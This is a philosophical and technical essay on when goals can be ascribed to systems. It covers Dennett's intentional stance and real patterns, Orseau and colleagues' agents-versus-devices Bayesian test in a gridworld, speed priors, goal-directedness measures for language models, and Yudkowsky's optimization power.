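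McCarthy says that describing a thermostat in terms of beliefs gains little. The rule "on below 19 degrees, off above 21, otherwise no change" is about as short as "keep the room near 20" together with an account of what the device can sense and do. He sees more benefit when we consider all possible thermostats, because their mechanisms for measuring temperature vary while the beliefs and the goal stay the same. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett proposes a stricter rule, the "unity condition", which allows intentional concepts only when they bring together episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. He thinks this would have kept Dennett from applying them to thermostats. The two views are closer than they look. The goal unifies nothing in a single thermostat, whose episodes already share one simple mechanism, but it does unify the episodes of thermostats with different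 designs.

Dennett accepts the thermostat as a minimal case of a system with beliefs, but doubts that its beliefs are about heat. The same control mechanism, attached to other sensors and switches, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Suppose we add an eye that can spot shivering people, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg in December is cold, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do, until we can hardly imagine one. Each addition also makes the goal more useful for shortening the description, since "keep the people in this room warm" now covers fuel purchases and weather reports as well as a switch.

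### When a pattern is real

Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) replaced the informal appeal to predictive power with a definition based on description length. Its example is six pictures, called frames, each made of 900 black or white dots. The same program printed all six. It made ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black with ten white, to form five black bars, a pattern Dennett calls *bar code*. It then added random noise, in a different amount for most frames.

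Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. This complete listing, the *bit map*, works equally well for any picture, even one with no pattern. A frame with little noise has a shorter description, such as "bar code, except at dots 57, 88, ...". By Dennett's definition, data contain a pattern if some description of them is more efficient than the bit map, whether or not anyone has found that description.

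How much shorter the description is depends on the noise. The rates below come from the reprint edited by Bedau and Humphreys. If the noise flips each dot independently at the stated rate, information theory gives the average number of bits an ideal code needs to record which dots were flipped.

| Frame | Share of dots flipped | Bits needed for the exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 73 |
| B | 10% | 422 |
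| A and C | 25% | 730 |
| E | 33% | 823 |
| F | 50% | 900 |

The description of bar code adds a small fixed number of bits to each row. For frame F the total is slightly above 900 bits, so mentioning bar code doesn't shorten the description, and the frame has no such pattern even though the same program made it. The total also depends on how the exceptions are encoded. Naming each flipped dot by its position takes about ten bits, which works for the nine or so exceptions in frame D, but the ninety in frame B would take about 900 bits and use up the whole saving.

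Dennett requires the system of description to be general, which rules out the shortcut of naming each frame with a letter and sending only the letter. Names for every possible frame of 900 dots would need up to 900 bits.

We often don't need the exact picture. If "bar code with 25% noise" is enough for our purposes, frames A and C count as the same. Because we can give up accuracy for brevity, two people can find different patterns in the same data. In Dennett's example, Jones sees bar code with a high noise rate, as in frame E. Brown finds some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he uses a more complicated pattern and expects only 5% errors. Each bets on the next dot and allows for his own error rate. Both get rich, and Jones may get richer because his predictions are easier to calculate, so he can place more bets.

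If we insist on reproducing the frame exactly, we can settle the dispute between Jones and Brown by comparing the total lengths of their descriptions. Jones needs about 823 bits for his exceptions and Brown about 258, so Brown's account is shorter overall if his extra pattern takes fewer than 565 bits to describe. The choice becomes a matter of taste only if the penalty for errors is small or the penalty for calculation is large. A simplicity test on rewards therefore needs an explicit penalty for exceptions.

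Dennett thinks that ties can happen with people as well. Brown and Jones might interpret the same woman, Ella, in ways that agree on most of her beliefs and desires but disagree on important predictions. Each might be right about as often as the other, with nothing in their record of successes that would help either to improve. In that case, he argues, both patterns are real and no deeper fact makes one of them her true beliefs. (For rewards, the no-free-lunch result gives a formal counterpart, in which several rewards fit the same behavior equally well.)

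### The argument carried over to rewards

Applied to policies, Dennett's definition yields an argument for the simplicity test:

1. A description captures a real pattern in some data only if it is shorter than the complete listing.

2. The behavior of a policy in every situation is data of this kind. The complete listing is a table with the probability of each action in each situation.

3. A reward, together with a planner and a list of exceptions, describes that behavior.

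4. An ascribed goal counts only if it captures a real pattern in the behavior.

Conclusion: an ascribed goal counts only if the reward, the planner and the exceptions together are shorter than the table.

The argument is valid, but its conclusion is too weak to exclude trivial ascriptions. A table of a language model's next-token probabilities needs an entry for every possible text and is therefore vastly longer than the network. The log-probability reward is only about as long as the network, so it passes the test by being much shorter than the table. This comparison only confirms the undisputed fact that the model's behavior has a pattern.

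Bar code raises the same difficulty. Its dots form as clear a real pattern as any, but nobody thinks they want anything. Compression shows that the data have order, but that order need not involve a goal.

Dennett's treatment of the lectern adds the requirement that the intentional description improve on the best description that doesn't mention goals, as well as on the bit map. But a description without goals can always include a copy of the reward and the planner, so the rival descriptions need a limit, either on their form (as in the Bayesian comparison of agents with devices) or on their computing time.

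McCarthy lists reasons for ascribing beliefs to a program even when we have its complete code. These reasons fit a comparison in which computation is limited. Simulating the program might be a billion times too slow. Its current state may be hidden from us, or we may want general statements that no finite number of simulations could establish. He adds that the difference between two programs may be easiest to express as a difference in what they believe. Similarly, the implicit reward expresses the difference between a tuned model and its reference.

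### Observers who don't need the stance

Robert Nozick objected to Dennett by imagining Martians with unlimited skill at physics, who could predict every movement on Wall Street from the motions of particles without ascribing desires to any broker. If a thermostat no longer counts as having beliefs once an engineer understands how it works, then we should not count as having beliefs for the Martians either.

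Dennett replies that the Martians would miss a real regularity. Suppose they predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. If they don't see that countless other finger movements, or another broker's, would have had the same effect on the market, they have missed it. In his prediction contest, a human hears Mrs. Gardner on the telephone asking her husband to bring home a bottle of wine, and predicts that within the hour a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian reaches the same answer only by computing every turn and near-collision on the way, and without the idea of an intention, it would see the human's success as magic.

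The reply shows that there is a regularity across the alternatives, but not that desires are the shortest way to state it when computing time is ignored. Dennett's example of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by one fixed rule, illustrates the difference. People can build a computer in this grid and have it play chess. Given the starting grid, the rule determines everything that follows, so the complete history has a very short description, and chess terms such as "checkmate" can't make it much shorter. The intentional stance saves work and information. A player who knows the board position, which takes a few hundred bits to describe, can guess the next move in seconds, while the physical calculation follows trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps.

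A related objection is that usefulness depends on the observer and so can't be a fact about the system. Dennett accepts that anyone is free to adopt the stance or not, but he holds that how well it works for those who adopt it is objective. He compares it with astrology, which would have made its subjects "astrological systems" if it had worked. The definition in terms of description length strengthens this reply, because a description is short or long regardless of who needs it. But Dennett also says that observers choose between equally good patterns on pragmatic grounds, so the objection is partly right.

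*Really Real Patterns* (2022) aims for a firmer realism by measuring how difficult it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as an instance of a pattern. If the system instantiates the pattern well, a short program can compute the interpretation. This test would exclude interpreting the ripples in a pond as a game of chess, for example, if the program had to list a separate translation for every ripple. A log-probability reward passes the test, since a few lines of code extract it from the model, so the test has to be used alongside the comparison with goalless descriptions.

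### The machine with every answer stored

Ned Block objected in 1981 that intelligence depends on what goes on inside a system. Imagine that programmers store every sensible conversation of up to an hour in a machine. Whatever someone types, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. It would converse as well as a person does, yet Block held that it has no intelligence of its own, because the programmers did all the thinking. The intentional stance works exactly as well for predicting the machine as for predicting a person who says the same things.

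One reply to Block is that his machine could never exist. Dennett observes that a ten percent increase in what a system must handle tends to multiply its internal complexity many times. The brain is finite and fast, so it must use compact general principles, and any physical system with our range would have to do the same. This reply is good evidence about real systems, but it doesn't fully answer Block, because he was asking what intelligence consists in, and a machine that is merely too big to build can still be a counterexample.

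The simplicity test has the same problem because it applies to a policy, and the policy is the same however the machine computes it. A stored table of human-like conversation may be astronomically large, but a much shorter program could produce the same replies. If a short reward fits those replies, the table counts as having a goal under the test. I think this result is acceptable for a test of whether the *policy* has a goal, as long as nobody takes it as evidence of thought. Excluding the table requires examining the mechanism too.

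Dennett produced a second set of frames by a nearly opposite process. He scattered dots around five centers, then repeatedly picked a small vertical window three dots high and gave all its dots the majority color. The result looks much like bar code with noise, although no step printed a bar. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if matching structures exist in the brain. Dennett thinks a belief can be a real pattern in behavior without such structures, and that whether they exist is a separate empirical question. Likewise, a short reward that fits a network's behavior doesn't show that the network represents that reward anywhere.

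### Excluding strange goals by their content

Other philosophers who define belief and desire by interpretation exclude bad interpretations by their content, regardless of length. They start from the problem that odd enough beliefs can make any action serve any desire. When a woman takes milk from the fridge, we suppose that she wants milk, but she might instead want to water the Moon and believe that drinking milk does it.

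David Lewis argued that a correct interpretation should therefore be reasonable as well as fit behavior. It should give people beliefs that suit their evidence and desires that someone in their position could intelligibly have. He also favored contents built from natural properties over gerrymandered ones. Wanting milk is a better interpretation than wanting milk until the year 2100 and gravel afterward, even if the two predict the same behavior today.

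Brevity gives the same verdict on the gravel case, as long as the language has a word for milk and none for the compound. Description length doesn't settle which language to use, and naturalness could also help there by fixing which words are basic. But a desire can be short to describe without being reasonable, since "wants gravel" is as short as "wants milk". And a full description of human desires would be long and untidy, yet nobody concludes that humans lack them.

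J.R.G. Williams, a more recent defender of this approach, requires the correct interpretation to make the agent rational in a demanding sense, so that it believes and acts as it ought to given its evidence. One deviant interpretation that concerns him confines a person's beliefs and desires to a small bubble of space around them. This interpretation fits the person's behavior well, since actions begin near the person, but someone with ordinary evidence ought to have beliefs about things farther away. A reward that scores only a language model's own outputs resembles this interpretation.

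Dennett relies on reasonableness more than the definition in *Real Patterns* suggests. His basic rule is to attribute the beliefs and desires that a system *ought* to have. For people, the list of desires begins with survival, the absence of pain, food and comfort, and attributing a bizarre desire requires a special explanation. The rule gives less guidance for machines. McCarthy suspected that many features of human motives are accidental and might be missing in a machine or a Martian, although solving similar problems would require similar intellectual structures. A test based on description length doesn't need a list of proper desires, which is its main advantage for artificial systems.

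### Language models from the intentional stance

*Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a forum post about AI safety, concludes from Dennett that people should stop arguing over whether future systems will "be agents" and ask how much sense it makes to treat a particular system as one, given what we know about it. Murray Shanahan was more cautious in an essay on how to talk about large language models, first circulated in 2022. He accepted the intentional stance as a convenient shorthand but warned that it misleads when the system converses fluently. He argued that someone who asks a bare language model who first walked on the Moon is really asking which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of human text.

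Shanahan's word-level description is accurate, but by Dennett's standard that doesn't settle whether a description in terms of goals is also good. A chess computer only executes instructions, yet we can still predict its moves by taking the intentional stance. For a language model, the answer depends on whether the ascription is meant to cover one prompt or the whole model. If a base model is continuing a miser's letter, ascribing greed may predict the text well, but the writer in the next prompt may be generous. A single reward for the whole model would have to specify what every possible writer wants, so its description would approach the length of the model itself.

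A chat model tuned to be polite is a better candidate for having a goal, because a single goal, politeness, helps explain its answers to many prompts. We can predict little about the wording of a particular answer from that goal, just as we can predict little about the exact words of a speech from a politician's loyalties. A KL tilt leaves the wording to the reference model, so the reward only has to describe what tuning changed.

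## Agents versus devices: comparing two kinds of description

Dennett's answer to the lectern example requires an ascribed goal to predict behavior better than a description without goals does, but he gives no procedure for scoring the two. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) give one in *Agents and Devices*. From a record of what a system observed and did, they calculate how probable its actions would be if it were a *device* and if it were an *agent*, then use Bayes' rule to get the probability that it is an agent.

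A device, in their sense, is an input-output rule that assigns a probability to each next action given the history. An agent is a goal together with near-optimal pursuit of it. They hold that anyone can describe any physical system in either way, so the resulting probability indicates which description works better for an observer with certain background knowledge and doesn't measure anything hidden inside the system.

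### The two mixtures

The observer doesn't know which device or which goal to consider, so the method averages over many of each. Write $x$ for the sequence of observations and $y$ for the sequence of actions. The device mixture and the agent mixture are

$$M_d(y \mid x) = \sum_d w_d\, d(y \mid x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad M_g(y \mid x) = \sum_u w_u\, \pi_u(y \mid x)$$

Here $d(y \mid x)$ is the probability that device $d$ produces those actions, and $\pi_u(y \mid x)$ is the same probability for an agent with reward function $u$. The weights $w$ are prior probabilities and add up to 1 within each mixture. Orseau and colleagues give the two mixtures a prior probability of one half each, which cancels out in Bayes' rule:

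$$P(\text{agent} \mid x, y) = \frac{M_g(y \mid x)}{M_g(y \mid x) + M_d(y \mid x)}$$

The agents make mistakes. An *epsilon-greedy* agent picks one of the best actions with probability $1-\epsilon$ and some other action with probability $\epsilon$. With four actions, one of them best, and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the best action has a probability of 90% and each of the others about 3.3%. Since the observer doesn't know $\epsilon$ either, the method averages over all values from 0 to 1. The average has a closed form. If the record has $T$ steps and the agent chose a best action on $T^+$ of them, then

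$$\pi_u(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{(T+1)\binom{T}{T^+}} \prod_{\text{best}} \frac{1}{n_k} \prod_{\text{other}} \frac{1}{A - n_k}$$

where $A$ is the number of actions and $n_k$ is how many of them were equally good at step $k$. The first product runs over the steps with a best action and the second over the rest. Suppose a record has ten steps, there is always a single best action out of four, and the system took it nine times. The formula gives $\frac{1}{11} \times \frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{3} = \frac{1}{330}$. A uniformly random choice at every step would produce the same record with a probability of about one in a million.

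Orseau and colleagues report the negative logarithm of each mixture's probability, which we can read as a code length. An ideal code spends $-\log_2 P$ bits on a message of probability $P$, so a description that makes the behavior more probable also makes it shorter to send. (They use natural logarithms, and one of their units is about 1.44 bits.) The prior enters in the same way. *Minimum description length*, as *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) summarizes it, chooses the explanation with the smallest sum of two lengths, that of the model and that of the data once the model is known. A mixture is never less probable than any one of its members multiplied by that member's weight. If each weight is $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length of the member's description, the cost of the mixture in bits is at most

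$$\ell(d) - \log_2 d(y \mid x)$$

for every device $d$, and likewise for every goal. The Bayesian comparison therefore sets a rule with its exceptions against a goal with its mistakes, as the simplicity test does, but it scores one record of behavior and not the policy in every possible situation.

### Six trajectories in a gridworld

The test world is a grid with walls and four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta) in fixed places. The system is a triangle, which the experimenter steers up, down, left or right to produce each trajectory. The agent mixture has four goals of equal weight, one per balloon, with a reward of 1 for reaching that balloon and 0 everywhere else. Orseau and colleagues compute the best moves from every cell for each goal.

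The device sees only the kind of cell it is facing and remembers its last move. Six kinds of cell and four possible last moves make 24 contexts, so there are $4^{24}$, or about $3 \times 10^{14}$, deterministic devices. The mixture also includes noisy devices, with a uniform prior over the action probabilities in each context, so its predictions adapt to the system's past actions. The first action in a new context has a probability of 1/4. If the system repeats that action each time the context recurs, its probability rises to 2/5, 3/6, 4/7 and so on.

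Running in circles shows how this learning shortens the description. If the loop has only four contexts, 25 steps visit each about six times, and the rule just given produces a total of about 18.1, close to the 18.01 Orseau and colleagues report. A lower score in the table means a shorter description, and the odds are calculated from the difference between the two scores.

| Trajectory | Device | Agent | Odds |
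|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles, 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 290 million to 1 for a device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 940 to 1 for an agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, where 36 suffice | 83.53 | 72.04 | 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Following the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | 110 billion to 1 for a device |
| Switching from one balloon to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | 700 trillion to 1 for an agent |
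| Random moves, 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 12 to 1 for a device |

For the straight run, the agent mixture gives the actions a probability of $e^{-11.31} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{-5}$ and the device mixture $e^{-18.16} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{-8}$. Dividing the first number by the sum of the two gives 0.9989, the probability that the triangle is an agent. (For wall-following, Orseau and colleagues print a gap of 17.24, although their own two scores differ by 25.46. The device wins by a wide margin either way.)

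The detour counts as an agent's behavior even though it takes almost twice as many steps as necessary. Orseau and colleagues explain this by the difficulty of reaching the blue balloon, which makes up for the wasted moves. They say that someone might be tempted to describe wall-following as "it wants to avoid walls", but not once they have the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right". None of the four goals concerns walls, so the agent mixture could not use that explanation. It probably would not have helped much, because many moves in open space avoid walls, so the goal wouldn't predict that the triangle keeps going straight. Similarly, in their example of a falling stone, "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why the stone's path is a parabola.

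When the goal switches, an agent mixture with fixed goals scores 92.14, worse than the device description. Orseau and colleagues therefore let the agent change goals with probability $1/(t+1)$ at step $t$, which lowers the score to 30.30. If the system never switches, this adds at most $\log(t+1)$ to the score. The mixture also gives a running probability that each balloon is the goal, and these probabilities settle on the green balloon only after the triangle passes the entrance to the middle corridor.

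For random moves, the 92% probability for the device shows only that the device mixture gives a slightly shorter description than the agent mixture. Neither captures a pattern, since describing each of the 100 moves as a one-in-four choice takes $100 \ln 4 \approx 138.6$ nats, which is shorter than both. Bayes' rule still divides all the probability between the two mixtures. For the detour, listing all 66 moves this way takes 91.5 nats. Both mixtures give shorter descriptions than that, and the agent mixture's is the shorter of the two. A careful use of the method should report the length of the plain listing as a third score, which plays the part of Dennett's bit map.

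### When every program counts as a device

The gridworld's device class is small, so the observer might miss a rule outside it. To make the method complete, Orseau and colleagues use the *Solomonoff prior*, which includes every program that computes a device and gives a program of $\ell$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell}$. A predictor with this prior learns to predict any computable behavior almost as well as the right program would.

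This generosity lets agents in by the back door. Take an interpreter, a program that contains the environment and a planner and needs $c$ bits. For any goal $u$, the interpreter followed by $u$ is a device of $\ell(u) + c$ bits that behaves exactly like the agent. Therefore

$$M_d \ge 2^{-c} M_g$$

and the odds in favor of an agent can never exceed $2^c$, however long we watch. It is the free-computation argument about rewards and policies again, now in terms of probabilities. If the interpreter takes 1,000 bits, odds of $2^{1000}$ to 1 still look like certainty. But all of that certainty comes from charging devices for the interpreter and agents nothing, and in a programming language with planning as a built-in instruction it would nearly vanish.

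The proposed remedy is a *speed prior*, which also penalizes running time. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) compares two versions. The one it introduces gives a program $p$ of length $|p|$ that runs for $t$ steps the weight $2^{-|p|}/t$, so doubling the running time lowers the weight as much as adding one bit to the program. Jürgen Schmidhuber's original version, from 2002, amounts to $2^{-2|p|}/t$, up to a constant factor. Under either version, a device that plans from scratch gets less weight the longer its planning takes.

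The penalty for computation time is small. A brute-force search of $10^{100}$ steps adds only 332 bits, about as many as forty characters of text, and in a small gridworld, where planning is quick, the penalty would hardly matter. Still, the agent description's possible advantage now grows with the difficulty of planning, whereas before it had a fixed limit. Nobody could run the method in this form, however. Filan and colleagues prove that neither version is computable in polynomial time, and their algorithm for their own version takes doubly exponential time.

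The speed prior creates a new problem because the agent mixture still isn't penalized for the computation that planning takes. Orseau and colleagues point out that if every device can also be described as an agent, then everything may look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest penalizing agents, for example by changing the weight of a goal from $2^{-\ell(u)}$ to $2^{-2\ell(u)}$. They don't say which speed prior they mean, and the choice matters a good deal.

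Suppose a device rule takes 1,000 bits and runs for a million steps (20 bits). A reward that copies the rule takes 1,050 bits, and a genuine goal that explains the same behavior takes 600 bits. All three fit the behavior perfectly, so we can compare them by description length alone.

| Description | Cost in bits if devices have weight $2^{-\lvert p\rvert}/t$ | Cost in bits if devices have weight $2^{-2\lvert p\rvert}/t$ |
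|---|---|---|
| Device rule | 1,020 | 2,020 |
| Copying reward, ordinary weight | 1,050 | 1,050 |
| Copying reward, doubled penalty | 2,100 | 2,100 |
| Genuine goal, ordinary weight | 600 | 600 |
| Genuine goal, doubled penalty | 1,200 | 1,200 |

With Schmidhuber's prior and the penalty at its ordinary weight, the copying reward easily beats the device, so everything looks like an agent. Doubling the penalty restores the balance. With the version from Filan and colleagues, the copying reward already loses by 30 bits at the ordinary weight. Doubling the penalty then overcorrects, and the genuine goal loses to a device rule that is 400 bits longer. A goal would then have to be roughly half the length of the device rule to count.

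### Adding the reward "do what this policy does"

The four balloon rewards are too simple to encode a policy, but the general definition lets a reward depend on the whole history of observations and actions. A policy can then trivially be ascribed the goal of doing what it already does. Suppose we add a fifth possible goal for the running-in-circles triangle, which gives a reward of 1 each time the triangle makes the move its circling rule prescribes. Each of the 25 moves is then the single best one, so the formula gives the sequence a probability of 1/26. With five equally likely goals, the agent mixture scores $\ln 26 + \ln 5 \approx 4.87$ against the device's 18.01. Adding this reward changes the odds from 290 million to 1 for a device to about 500,000 to 1 for an agent.

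Only the prior can prevent this, by giving the copying reward a weight below about one in 2.5 million, or 21.3 bits. A simplicity prior comes very close. If the loop uses four contexts, the reward must specify which four of the 24 they are (13.4 bits) and a move for each (8 bits), for a total of 21.4 bits. The agent then scores 18.07 and the device 18.01. The scores are this close by coincidence, but they have to be roughly equal because the reward and the device encode the same table.

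The zero reward, on the other hand, needs no special treatment, because here too it fits only uniformly random behavior.

The average over $\epsilon$ includes values near 1, and an agent with $\epsilon = 1$ always avoids the best action. Suppose that a mouse in a corridor can only go left or right, and that it runs away from the cheese at every one of $T$ steps. Under the goal of reaching the cheese, the closed form gives this behavior a probability of $1/(T+1)$, the same as if the mouse had always run toward the cheese. Armstrong and Mindermann call a planner and a reward *compatible* with a policy if together they produce it, so a planner that always errs can make the wrong reward compatible with the mouse's policy. Restricting $\epsilon$ to values below one half would remove this case, but it would require a judgment about how irrational an agent may be.

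### Widening the device class

A device in the gridworld can't detect a balloon until it faces one. Suppose we add the rule "take the first step of the shortest path to the magenta balloon", which is also an input-output rule, and give it 1% of the device mixture's weight. On the straight run, this rule predicts as well as an agent whose goal is the magenta balloon. The odds in favor of an agent fall from 940:1 to about 24:1, and they would be even if the rule had a weight of 25%. The original margin depended on leaving this rule out of the mixture.

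That was a reasonable choice, since the rule contains a planner and a goal and so arguably describes an agent in other words. But the method then depends mainly on where the line between the two classes is drawn, and that choice needs its own defense. The device class used in the experiment is narrow in a way that suits it. Orseau and colleagues also mention a prior that depends on the observer's knowledge and computing limits, which seems closer to Dennett's own view.

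The method may also produce false agents for a reason other than too narrow a device class. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object in *Discovering Agents* that it considers only what a system actually does, so it may classify as an agent something that is optimal by accident, such as a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe.

Suppose a wind-up toy in a gridworld always moves right and happens to face a magenta balloon across 25 empty cells. Under the device mixture, repeating one action 25 times in one context has a negative log-probability of 8.09. Under the agent mixture, making 25 best moves toward one of four goals has a negative log-probability of $\ln 26 + \ln 4 \approx 4.64$. The toy is therefore classified as an agent with a probability of 97%. If someone moved the balloon and wound the toy up again, it would still go right, and the device mixture would soon give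 its behavior a higher probability than the agent mixture does.

Kenton and colleagues propose a definition based on that kind of intervention, in which an agent is anything that would choose a different policy if its actions had different effects. In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares on slippery ice, with cheese on the right 90% of the time. If the experimenter changes this to 10% and the mouse knows it, the mouse goes left if it is an agent. They also raise a second objection, that in very small settings there is nothing to compress. With a single choice between two options, both mixtures give the observed choice a probability of 1/2, so the verdict stays at 50% whatever the system does. A system can still pass the adaptation test in that setting, but only if someone can run the intervention.

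### The AlphaGo policy network

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat leading human Go players, includes a policy network that plays at a high level without looking ahead, reacting only to the current position. Orseau and colleagues argue that there is still strong reason to take the intentional stance toward this network, because a mechanical description would consist mostly of a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at the game of go" is very short.

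They offer this as an informal illustration and never compute the scores. The goal alone leaves many of the network's choices unpredicted. Apart from the preference for quick wins that discounting adds, a reward for winning makes all winning moves equally good, and against a perfect opponent every move in a lost position is equally good. The agent mixture would spread its probability over all of these moves, while the list of weights gives the network's exact preferences. The epsilon-greedy model also treats the network's mistakes as random, although they probably follow patterns. A fair comparison has to add the information needed to specify all these choices to the length of the goal's description, and after enough recorded games that addition could exceed the length of the weights.

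Kenton and colleagues, however, generally don't count such a network as an agent, because a frozen policy won't change if someone alters the consequences of its moves. They do count the training process that produced it. Likewise, they count a thermostat as an agent only together with its designers, who would have built it differently if the heater cooled the room.

### What the two classes would be for a language model

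Orseau and colleagues ran no experiments on language models, so the classes of agents and devices have to be built from scratch. Epsilon-greedy agents would predict text poorly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each token other than the best one takes at least 15.6 bits to encode, because the agent treats all its errors as equally likely, and a sampled text contains many such tokens. Soft-optimal agents are the natural replacement.

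For a base model, the devices would be next-token predictors and the goals would be rewards on completions. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) treats probability distributions as agents, derives utilities from them, and notes that this formulation captures the training objective of language models. On that reading, every base model can be described as an agent whose reward is its own log-probability. It can also be described as a device, and the two descriptions are equally complex up to a constant, so the posterior would depend on which description that constant made simpler.

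The amount of text observed also matters. Listing a million tokens takes 15.6 million bits, but the parameters of a billion-parameter model take up to 16 billion. With so little text, an observer who counts the bits in every parameter would prefer a crude table of common word pairs to the network that wrote it. The observer could favor the network only with an enormous amount of text or, as in the simplicity test, by treating the whole policy as known.

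A tuned model allows a better comparison if the length of the reference model counts against neither side. The agents are then KL tilts of the reference by some reward, weighted by the length of the reward, and the devices are direct lists of how the probabilities changed. In the earlier example with three completions per prompt, the tuned model favors the second one by a reward of 1. Each sampled answer favors the tilt over the unchanged reference by 0.12 nats on average, so a 100-bit rule makes up for its length after about 570 answers. A device that lists the favored completion separately for each prompt needs nine answers per prompt to make up for the length of its entries, or nine million answers for a million prompts. As before, the agents keep this advantage only while the device class excludes the few lines of code that compute a tilt.

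### Later versions of the comparison

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) is the closest successor. Xu and Rivera measure how much more likely a policy is to result from finding a near-optimal policy for a random reward than from drawing a policy at random. Sparse rewards, which are nonzero in only a few places, stand in for simple goals. They estimate the ratio by training a classifier to tell the two kinds of policy apart. The method needs less computation, but it replaces the device mixture with a uniform distribution over all policies, in effect Dennett's bit map, so a reactive rule no longer gets a higher probability for being simple.

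In random worlds with ten states and four actions, the classifier could separate optimal policies from random ones, and the most useful feature was whether a policy stayed in one state forever. The classifiers did less well beyond their training data. In a game where a taxi delivers passengers, Xu and Rivera altered 70 to 80 actions of trained policies so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The classifiers rated these broken policies about as goal-directed as the intact ones. Xu and Rivera take this as negative evidence and call the generalization results in this game inconclusive.

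They also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an open language model from Meta, on math problems, scoring it on one random token per sequence, on ten, or on all of them. A classifier trained on the network's internal activations put the three kinds of model in the correct order of sparsity, even on a second dataset. So sparse training leaves a detectable trace. It is much less clear whether the classifier detects goals, since all three models learned to imitate the same sort of text and differed only in how often they received a score. Sparsity is also a weak proxy for simplicity, as the letter-counting reward showed.

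*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) also measures how well a goal predicts behavior, but it uses the principle of maximum entropy to derive its model of an imperfect agent, and it does so for any variable in a causal model. It can also search over utility functions represented by a neural network instead of relying on four hand-picked goals. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) criticize this measure because goals come at every level of detail. A tennis player may behave the same way whether they want to win the match or to win it by a certain margin. This criticism is less damaging for Orseau and colleagues' question, because the agent mixture adds up the probability of all the goals that fit without choosing between them, but it matters for anyone who wants to know *which* goal the system has.

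Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such measures indicate only how well a formal model fits a system, and that goal-directedness can't be considered objective. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) similarly holds that any verdict on agency is relative to prior commitments, such as which goals count as meaningful. Orseau and colleagues had conceded this from the start. Their method expresses these commitments as explicit weights that others can dispute, but it doesn't determine what the weights should be.

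*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) doesn't use weights. It checks whether a system's internal dynamics are consistent with holding beliefs about a partly hidden world and acting optimally on them. But consistency alone doesn't rule out trivial goals, such as the zero reward.

Recent work on agents built from language models has mostly tested one candidate goal at a time, often by comparing an agent's actions with an optimal policy. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also makes controlled changes to the environment and looks for traces of the goal in the model's internal representations. The changes serve the same purpose as moving the balloon in front of the wind-up toy. Comparing the agent with an optimal policy measures how well the goal fits, but not whether a short rule without any goal would fit just as well.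 Testing that also requires specifying the device class, and researchers have not agreed on one for language models.

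## Measuring goal-directedness by how hard the goal is to achieve

Comparing a system with chance requires no list of goalless rules. If a system achieves something that random behavior would almost never achieve, that is evidence that the system was aiming at it. If random behavior achieves the goal half the time, ascribing the goal explains very little. The zero reward fails this test because every policy does equally well by it. A reward that only restates the policy is harder to exclude, since hardly any other policy does as well by it.

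### Optimization power

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a way to measure how improbable an achievement is. The method ranks all possible outcomes by the preferences ascribed to the system and finds the fraction that are at least as good as the one that occurred. The *optimization power*, in bits, is the negative base-2 logarithm of that fraction.

Suppose a machine sets ten coins in a row, and we think it wants as many heads as possible. There are 1,024 possible rows.

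| Heads in the row | Rows at least as good | Optimization power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10.0 bits |
| 9 | 11 | 6.5 bits |
| 8 | 56 | 4.2 bits |
| 5 | 638 | 0.7 bits |

But whichever row the machine produced, someone could claim that it wanted exactly that row. Then only one row is good enough, and the machine scores the full 10 bits. Yudkowsky raises this problem himself when he asks how we know that no mind wanted the random-looking result of thirty coin tosses. He answers that viewing a system as an optimizer is useful only if stating what it wants and how powerful it is shortens the total message needed to describe what we observe.

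The coins show how optimization power relates to message length. Listing a row takes 10 bits. If we know the machine got at least nine heads, only 11 rows remain, and picking one takes about 3.5 bits. The optimization power is the 6.5 bits saved, from which we subtract the bits needed to state the goal and the level of success. The goal "exactly this row" saves 10 bits and takes 10 bits to state, so the message gets no shorter. For a single row, even "as many heads as possible" may take more than 6.5 bits to state. If the machine gets at least nine heads in each of a hundred rows, the saving is 654 bits, and the goal only has to be stated once. Yudkowsky says similarly in the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power* that for a single problem, naming the goal may not compress the message much more than naming the output.

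His second condition requires that no description without optimization be better, and this is what excludes Dennett's lectern. Describing a system as an optimizer is useful when we can predict a narrow final outcome but not the steps that lead to it.

Without the second condition, a trivial device can have an enormous score. One commenter compared two tasks that each require ten million bits of output. In one, the bits must alternate between 0 and 1. In the other, they must form a pleasant song when played as an MP3 file. Only two strings pass the first test, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, even though a few lines of code can produce them. Far more strings are pleasant songs, so a song scores lower. Yudkowsky replied that the alternating string would be harder to find for someone who could only guess and learn whether the guess was right, and that we think it is easy because we immediately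 see the short program. Optimization power therefore doesn't measure effort or impressiveness.

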